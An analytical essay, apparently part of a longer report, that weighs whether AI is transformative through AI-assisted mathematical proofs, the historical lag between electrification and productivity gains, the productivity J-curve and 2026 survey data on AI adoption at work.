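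Hardly anyone would accept a definition of transformative technology that excludes the automobile, yet requiring a technology to deepen understanding would exclude it. It makes more sense to report understanding, invention and welfare separately under the outcome benchmark, without requiring all three. Deeper understanding can still be necessary for a narrower claim, such as that a technology has transformed a science. The objection that nobody can follow AI's proofs therefore has much more force against the claim that AI has transformed mathematics than against the claim that AI is transformative.

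### AI's results in mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Checking a proof by reading it requires following its steps, so these nine at least partly passed the first check. But a reader can follow every step without being able to explain why the conjecture failed.

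On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and people could check it long before they could explain it. The conjecture concerns rules, built from polynomials, that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a certain quantity calculated from a rule's rates of change is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be undone near any point. The conjecture said that such a rule could also be undone everywhere. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge said that the question came from a prompt by Akhil Mathew and that an AI system, Claude Fable, had helped to find the counterexample.

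Baez (2026) posted the formula that day with three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. A teenager could check this by hand without learning where the formula came from. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao began making sense of it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026). He noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but most unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, later explained which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but called its coefficients an open problem.

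On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. She complained that much of the text was unclear and that it named earlier results without explaining how it used them.

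Some of the proofs became clear quickly. One concerned the number of colours needed to paint every point of a plane so that points one unit apart always differ in colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four aren't enough. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed that OpenAI had ruled out five colours by searching for a bigger network, but five days after the release he was explaining that it had used a different method. The proof shows that if any five-colouring exists, a five-colouring that is well behaved in a technical sense also exists, and that no well-behaved five-colouring is possible. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but using them to reach a conclusion about all colourings was new. Gasarch's account clearly passes the first check, and the idea looks like one people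 could try on other problems.

Number theorists also made fast progress in understanding a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported within two weeks that experts had worked out how the proof worked. They found unexpected connections between existing concepts, but no new concepts. It helped that the proof used techniques pioneered by two of the people reading it, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn.

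In the case of minimum spanning trees, human authors clarified an AI's ideas before publishing them. The problem is to connect every point in a network, such as the houses on a power grid, at the lowest total cost. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). "Linear time" means the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means the algorithm makes no random choices. The three wrote, as quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify, so at least three people could explain the algorithm on the day it appeared.

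The result also answered an old question. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm and proved that no other could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast it was. If any algorithm of this kind runs in linear time, theirs does too, so computer scientists had apparently had a linear-time method for 24 years without knowing it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

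The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and had no accompanying written paper. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that an earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take over eight years.

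It took one day to establish that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified on 21 November that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independently written programs accepted the logic. None of these checks required anyone to know how the proof worked. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

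People learned the proof's outline within days. A reading project's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean code to fill the gap. Even Alpöge, who had guided the early stages, said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. By late November, several people could outline the argument, but nobody had publicly explained all of it.

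However, mathematicians can already use the theorem. Many papers prove results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results no longer depend on an unproven assumption. This adds to knowledge without adding much understanding. The gain is smaller than it would have been in September because, as Radziwiłł told Quanta, most of the consequences already follow from the weaker version, which experts do largely understand.

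Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would not call the Lean code a proof. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something mathematicians can grasp and share. Tao (2026) comes close to this view in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written three months earlier. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it, and suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. But the theorem is true whatever anyone calls the code, and it seems more useful to say that mathematicians know it is true but don't yet understand why.

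### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may believe that they understand something better than they do, that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or that the tools have no point of view.

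Mathematicians were quick to say that they didn't understand the Riemann proof. People are more likely to overestimate their understanding when a result comes with a readable explanation. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with both a written argument and a Lean version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the two don't correspond. Someone who had studied the written version and heard that the proof was "checked in Lean" could sincerely but wrongly believe they understood the argument that the computer had checked.

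Good writing can make readers overestimate how well they understand an argument. Tao points out that human authors show where they had difficulty, for example with an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that readers learn from these signs where to slow down. AI can write up the hard steps as smoothly as the easy ones. The remedy is to have people explain what they think they understand. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked.

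There is also some evidence for the second illusion. Hao, Xu and colleagues found that AI-assisted research was associated with a 5 percent narrower range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists who built on the same work. They could not randomly assign scientists to use AI, so part of the pattern may reflect which fields adopted AI first. The narrowing of topics is also small, and AI's proofs in mathematics often combine distant fields. Still, if AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data, counting results won't reveal the questions they neglect.

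Too many papers can also leave too little time for reading. The arXiv limited each person to two papers a month to protect its moderators, but this didn't reduce the total. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that October's submissions reached 42,152, then a record. Reading each of those papers carefully for an hour would take about 21 people a full working year. The cap is evidence that attention is scarce, but not that the papers contain less understanding than before.

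### Explanation after discovery

The usual reply to these worries is that explanation often comes after discovery, as it did with steam. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers took this view of the Navier–Stokes proof, which they expected people to need some weeks to understand. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis followed roughly the same order, with the proof coming before the understanding. AI may also do more of the explaining itself. Tao describes a trial in which experts graded AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition, and at least one of four systems passed on seven of them.

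The reply is convincing for any single result, but less so for hundreds at once. If one group of specialists needed two weeks for each of OpenAI's October results, finishing them all would take about 14 years. Many groups can work in parallel, but they need a reason to. Journals and hiring committees mostly reward whoever proves a theorem first. Tao wants them to give more credit for explaining results and working them into textbooks, which he considers the slowest and most valuable stage.

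Thurston had seen rapid progress harm a field. In the early 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they heard he was solving all its problems. He thought there was plenty left to do, but his papers had given readers the theorems without the way of thinking behind them. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching the background and left some of the theorems for others to prove, and that field grew.

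## Judging a technology before its effects are complete

A technology can take even longer to change work and output than people take to explain how it works. Someone who judged the electric motor in 1900 would probably have called it a decent way to save coal. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around it.

### How factories electrified

In the early 1880s, a typical factory ran on one steam engine or waterwheel, which turned a long metal shaft hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

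American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, and they changed the arrangement in stages:

1. A large motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A department could then stand in a separate wing, or work late without turning every shaft in the building.
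3. Finally, each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. It became the most common one around the 1920s. With the shafts gone, managers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

Giving each group of machines its own electric motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so this reduced total costs by less than 1 percent. The gain in output could be far larger. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who were producing 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports may overstate the typical gain, because manufacturers whose motors had disappointed them were probably less likely to report to engineering societies.

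| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour in manufacturing (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5 percent | 146 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 187 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 322 |

Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. In the next ten years it rose by 72 percent. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find the same break in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by under 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by over 5 percent a year in 1919–29. This growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

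Much of the delay was sensible. A manufacturer with a sound building full of shafts had little reason to scrap it, and power from the utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914–17. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962. Machines also had to be redesigned to take individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30 percent of their range. Cheap power, redesigned lathes and new floor plans were complementary innovations, and the motor was far less useful without them.

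Changes in the labor market also contributed to the growth, alongside the motor. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. A comparison of industries by David and Wright, used in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), implies that unit drive accounted for 2.4 points of the 5.3 percent a year, a little under half.

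Newer research casts doubt on how slow the gains were. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American industries with different energy needs, in counties at different distances from early hydroelectric plants, and found "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* studied individual North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and found that those who electrified raised their productivity relative to those who didn't. Both findings are compatible with the national figures if factories gained soon after converting but most converted late. In that case, comparing factories could have revealed the effect years before it appeared in the national totals.

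The surge may also have been largely American. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou examined electricity use in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no general boost to productivity. David and Wright had described a milder surge in Britain, where annual growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity rose from 0.6 percent before 1913 to 1.9 percent in 1924–37. They thought British factories had roughly caught up with American ones in electrification by the late 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou instead measured electricity per worker and found that Britain, though widely electrified, had only reached the American level of 1920 by the mid-1930s, as had the other three countries.

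### Solow's paradox and the surge of the late 1990s

In 1987, after businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* with the story of the factory motor, pointing out that in 1900 people could have said much the same about dynamos, the machines that generated electricity.

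Crafts puts the lag between a technology and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years for Watt's steam engine and about 40 for electricity, counting from Watt's patent of 1769 and the first commercial power stations of the 1880s. The lag depends on the starting date. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 would make steam's lag nearly 140 years.

Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much of computers so soon. In 1979 computers supplied only about half a percent of the services that American firms got from their equipment, which was too small a share to raise national productivity much, however good the machines were.

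Later statistics made David's analogy look very good. American output per hour grew by 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 and by 2.43 percent a year in 1996–2001, which cut the time it would take to double from about 45 years to about 29. Part of the gain came from making better computers, but total factor productivity also grew faster in the rest of the economy, especially in industries that used computers heavily.

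The surge in productivity growth ended in about 2004. In a 2017 article, the economist Chad Syverson put growth in American output per hour at 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent in 2005–15. His 2022 talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, shows slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Economists have offered three main explanations.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon ranks computing and the internet below electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and a few other inventions. He does so because those earlier inventions changed nearly everything people did at home and at work, and many of the changes, such as no longer having to carry water into the house, could happen only once. By his estimates, U.S. total factor productivity grew by 1.89 percent a year in 1920–70, by 1.03 percent in 1994–2004 and by 0.40 percent in 2004–14.

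Gordon had earlier asked readers to choose between keeping only what was invented up to 2002, including a laptop and Amazon, and also having everything invented since but losing running water and indoor toilets. Hardly anybody would give up the toilet. This is a fair way to ask whether the ten years after 2002 were disappointing, but it doesn't rank computing against plumbing well, because people who choose the toilet also keep their computer, email and web search.

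Other economists blame the slowdown on mismeasurement, since so much of what the internet provides is free. Syverson tested this idea in the 2017 article. Without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, and the estimates he reviewed of the internet's uncounted benefits were far smaller. Nor had countries that used more digital technology slowed down more. Statisticians were also already missing free services in the 1990s, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it got worse after 2004. It may well conceal a gain in welfare, but it's unlikely to account for most of the missing output.

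That leaves delay. On this view, the surge was the reward for one round of computing, and firms are still reorganising for the next.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how delay can make official productivity figures too low at first and too high later. This happens because statisticians count a new computer as investment, and now software and research too, but mostly leave out the months that staff spend working out how to use the new technology.

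An invented firm's staff work 100,000 hours a year and produce $5 million of goods. One year they spend 10,000 of those hours redesigning the work around a new system, so production falls to $4.5 million. The redesign also creates know-how, assumed to be worth the $500,000 it cost. The next year, everyone returns to production, and the new methods raise it to $5.4 million. Using the know-how for that year has a value, as using a machine would, and here it is $100,000.

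| | Before | Redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | $5.4 million |
| Know-how created | None | $0.5 million | None |
| Know-how used | None | None | $0.1 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Corrected productivity | 100 | 100 | 106 |

Official figures count the 10,000 hours as an input but leave out what they produced, so productivity seems to fall by 10 percent. Later, the figures include the extra goods but leave out the know-how that helped make them, so productivity seems to rise to 8 percent above its starting level. Counting the know-how as an input reduces that rise to about 6 percent (5.4 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 1.06). On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it began, roughly in the shape of a J.

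Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 percent above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software had been counted. A gap that large doesn't explain the productivity slowdown by itself, because hidden investment would also need to have grown unusually fast after 2004.

The correction also assumes that the know-how has value. If the redesign produced nothing of value, the firm lost $500,000 of production and the official figure of 90 was right. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer the value of such assets from share prices, which partly reflect investors' hopes, and those hopes were a poor guide to the value of internet companies in 1999.

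An initial dip after adopting a technology can end in gains for some adopters and not for others. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes a study of electronic medical records by David Dranove and others. Hospitals in cities with plenty of health IT workers tended to cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. In the second year, a manager at either kind of hospital could have said that the benefits were still to come.

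Even when an industry improves, the firms that struggled at first may not be the ones that benefit. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) studied French cotton mills that adopted spinning machines during the industrial revolution in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*. Nobody knew the best way to lay out such a mill, so owners tried different plans. As a result, productivity was low on average and varied widely. It grew quickly in later decades, mainly because the worst mills disappeared and newcomers copied better layouts.

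### The trouble with waiting longer

If steam took 80 years to show its effects, a supporter of any disappointing technology can ask for another 50. David and Wright recognized this problem in 1999, arguing that history could show it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to come.

The evidence for these lags also comes from a biased sample, because economists studied steam and electricity after both had succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts expect 20 technologies to transform the economy and 4 eventually do. After twenty years, none of the 20 has affected national productivity. The history of the electric motor would lead people to expect this delay in the 4 successes, but the 16 failures also show no effect, so the lack of an effect leaves each technology's chance at 4 in 20.

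Now suppose that leading users had reorganised profitably around 3 of the 4 successes and 4 of the 16 failures. A technology with this sign would have a 3 in 7 (43 percent) chance of success, compared with 1 in 13 (8 percent) for one without it. The sign is useful because it is more common among successes than among failures, and finding that out requires studying the failures too.

A supporter who asks for patience should therefore say what will appear in the meantime, and by when. One possible list, counting from the first commercial sale, is:

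1. Within 10 years, the price falls and keeps falling. The price that matters is that of the finished job, such as an hour of light, and not only that of the machine.
2. Within 20 years, leading users have reorganised their work and are doing better than similar firms that haven't, even after paying for the change.
3. Within 40 years, productivity is growing faster in the sectors that use the technology heavily than in comparable sectors that don't.
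4. Within 50 years, productivity has risen across the whole economy, provided those sectors are a large part of it.

The deadlines are loosely based on electricity. Anyone who finds them too strict can set longer ones, but only at the start. Missing a deadline should make people less confident in the technology without settling the matter, as the three worked examples show.

| What should appear | Steam, from 1769 | Electricity, from 1882 | Internet, from 1995 |
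|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price | By 1800, then not again until after 1830 | Near good water power by 1895, widely after about 1914 | From the start |
| Reorganisation by leading users | Railways from 1830 | 1890s | By about 2000 |
| Sector productivity | Cotton, perhaps 1847–60 | Manufacturing, 1920s | Late 1990s, mixed up with computers |
| Aggregate productivity | 1850–70 | 1920s | No clear rise of its own |

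Steam missed most of the deadlines on the list. Reorganisation was due by 1789, higher productivity in the sectors that used steam by 1809 and higher aggregate productivity by 1819, but each came at least thirty years late. The price also stopped falling for a generation. Crafts puts the annual cost of running one horsepower at £33.5 in 1760 and £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, even though most other prices had fallen by 1830. An investor who applied the price test strictly in 1829 would have rejected the steam engine a year before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

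Electricity only partly followed this order. Some manufacturers reorganised in the 1890s, long before power was cheap for everyone, because they had built near Niagara Falls or other sources of cheap hydroelectricity. The price that leading users pay is therefore the better early sign. The last two signs arrived together. Over the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by about 76 percent in manufacturing and by 22 percent in the whole private economy, and manufacturing accounted for much of the wider rise. Aggregate productivity is therefore of little use as an early sign.

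The internet shows good early signs of being transformative. Agrawal and his co-authors discuss a survey of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000, which found that firms in large cities were more likely to have adopted the advanced systems that required them to change how they worked, while email and web browsing were slightly more common in smaller places. But the productivity surge began in about 1995, when few firms did much online, so earlier investment in computers must have caused much of it. Productivity growth slowed when broadband and smartphones spread. By the dates on the list, an aggregate effect from the internet would still count if it appeared by 2045, which is a long time to allow for a technology that most office workers already use all day.

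### Nuclear power and 3D printing at home

A fair test of the list includes technologies that fell short of predictions. Nuclear power became a useful industry in the United States but did not transform the economy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000. There were 104 that year, supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity.

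Rising construction costs were a warning that nuclear power might not become cheap in the United States. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs per kilowatt roughly tripled across the American reactors that builders started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An observer in the mid-1970s could have seen that reactors were getting more expensive as builders gained experience. Supporters of nuclear power blame regulation, and they can point to South Korea, where costs fell. They may be right that the United States would have had cheap reactors under different conditions, but the forecast was about what would happen under the actual ones.

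Nuclear power was also never likely to change how work was organised. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so a factory owner had no reason to change anything unless electricity became far cheaper. Devine makes a similar point about the earlier switch from water to steam, which left the shafts and belts in place. French offices work much like German ones, even though France gets most of its electricity from reactors.

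Around 2012, many people expected households to print items such as replacement parts and toys instead of buying them. In 2013 President Obama said that 3D printing had the potential to revolutionise the way people make almost everything. That year Stratasys, a maker of industrial 3D printers, paid about $400 million for MakerBot, the best-known maker of desktop ones. By 2016 MakerBot had sold a total of 100,000 printers and no longer manufactured them itself.

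Falling prices would have been a misleading sign for home 3D printing. Desktop printers went from around $2,000 to a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists have since bought millions of them, but families that owned one went on shopping as before, and shops didn't replace their stock with files to download. Designing an object takes skill, printing it takes hours, and most households seldom need small plastic parts. Hearing-aid makers, however, switched almost entirely to printed shells because every ear needs its own shape. Anyone who had looked for changed routines instead of falling prices could have told the two markets apart within a few years.

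Two failures can't show how reliable the list is, especially since both were well known before anyone applied it. A proper test would take an old set of forecasts, such as every technology a business magazine called revolutionary in 1990, and check each technology for the signs without knowing how it turned out.

### Whether lags are getting shorter

According to Crafts, information technology had a shorter lag than steam or electricity, which gives some support to the idea that new technologies now pay off sooner. Roots of Progress (2024) observes that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades.

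There are also reasons to expect AI to change how work gets done. To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 needed power lines, motors and often a new building, whereas a firm today can use AI through the computers and internet connections it already has. AI might also do some of the redesign itself, by rewriting old software or drafting new procedures, which electric motors could not do.

The case against expecting AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies starts with what delayed them. University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises Crafts's research, lists gradual improvement of the technology, slowly falling equipment prices and the time it takes to change organisations. Better software and existing networks reduce the first two delays but do less for the third, because managers still have to agree on new jobs, retrain people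 and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. The hospitals that were worse off after six years already had computers. Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and employment* concludes that AI is unlikely to be adopted much faster than earlier innovations were.

Rapid improvement can even lead a firm to delay an expensive redesign. If it expects next year's system to handle a job that this year's can't, it may wait, and it may do the same the year after. But some of the obstacles that Roots of Progress listed in 2024, such as AI's "scant ability to plan", have shrunk much faster than a forecast of decades would suggest.

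People who expect a shorter lag can date their predictions. If AI takes half as long as the list above allows, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, leading users should have reorganised profitably by about 2032, and the sectors that use AI most should be pulling ahead by about 2042. Someone who expects the whole economy to change by 2030 is predicting a much shorter lag than in any of the three worked examples, and should expect to see leading users reorganising already.

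## How far AI has changed work

Some leading users of AI have begun to reorganise their work, most visibly in software. The same four measurements used for the car can show how typical they are: how many people use the technology, how much of their work they use it for, whether they drop the old method, and whether they reorganise their work around the new one.

### Who uses it

The share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at work rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Generative AI here means tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video. The figures come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults, with and without jobs, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

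The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. In the first result, from September 2023, 3.7 percent did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, the figure was 25.0 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series that the consultancy Kent Applied keeps up to date.

Roughly a third of that rise came from new wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said yes. It then asked whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to 17 percent. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, describes a second change. Since 19 October 2026 the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, and has explained that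 this used to be called AI. The share was 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 percent just after, so the new term seems to have confused few firms.

Firms have also adopted AI slightly faster than they expected. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20 to 23 percent of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to be using it within six months, and nearly 25 percent were using it by early October.

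Other counts are much higher. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. Ramp, a business payments company, records which of its customers pay for an AI product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses, but Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that it covers only businesses in Ramp's data. Benaich also reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which over a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) adds a survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

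| Who was counted | What counted as use | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | Any business function, past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more staff | The same, averaged over six surveys | October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
| US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | Spring 2026 | 45% | FRED |
| US employees | AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
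| Businesses in Ramp's data | Paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Executive says the firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

All of these figures could be right. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 5 workers each and one firm with 505, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, and that one firm employs just over half of all workers. If half of its staff use AI themselves, about a quarter of all workers use AI. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, those with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

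Allen thinks this difference in who is counted is probably the main reason the surveys disagree. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a later Census Bureau working paper, suggests it is only part of the reason. The paper weights the Bureau's own answers by employment, which raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. That closes only about a quarter of the gap with the executives' figure, which was 78 percent at about the same time. Some of the rest may come from executives who feel they ought to be using AI, and some from small-business owners who think the Census question means something more serious than asking a chatbot to edit an email.

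For the practice benchmark, the survey of workers is the most useful of these, because it counts the people whose practice might have changed.

### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. For the personal computer, that is the IBM PC in August 1981; for the internet, its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995; and for generative AI, ChatGPT in November 2022. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work. Generative AI had reached 45 percent after three and a half years. Computers reached that share in about 1993, according to David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who used later rounds of the government survey that produced the 1984 figure.

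Generative AI has spread faster than the internet did. About 20 percent of Americans were online in the internet's second year and 60 percent in its seventh. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI for any purpose in May 2026.

The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because an employer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine for each user. Bick and his co-authors acknowledge that equal adoption therefore needn't mean equal benefit. People could also buy an Apple II from 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's adoption look even slower. AI's faster adoption is good evidence that it is easy to try.

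### How much of the working day

The share of workers who use generative AI is much larger than the share of work hours in which they use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 percent of employed Americans used it for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. They used it during 6.3 percent of all work hours, a total that includes the hours of people who didn't use it. That averages about two and a half hours per worker in a 40-hour week.

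Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2 percent of work hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. To obtain such figures, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work last week without generative AI. Across occupations, spending 10 percentage points more time with AI is associated with saving about 3.5 percentage points more time. By that ratio, an hour of work with AI would have taken about 81 minutes without it.

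FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using the tools more. The worker survey only weakly supports this, because average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work have been flat since late 2024. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours has come from new users.

Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI. Yet among the roughly two thousand detailed tasks in the official classification, the highest rate of AI use among workers who do the task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. The rate was zero for driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients, though some of the zeros may be based on as few as 20 people.

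Workers doing the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in use, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Experience may account for part of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues compared people in broadly similar occupations, some of whom happened to have more tasks for which other workers commonly use AI. A 10-point rise in the share of a person's other tasks done with AI went with a rise of 5 to 7 points in the chance of using it for a given task. If people learn to use AI on easy tasks and then try it on others, its use should spread to more of their tasks even if AI does not improve. But keen users may also seek out jobs with suitable tasks, which would produce some of the same pattern.

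### Old methods and new arrangements

Evidence on the last two measurements is more limited, but it suggests that most firms have added AI to their existing work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take over any of them, and that 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

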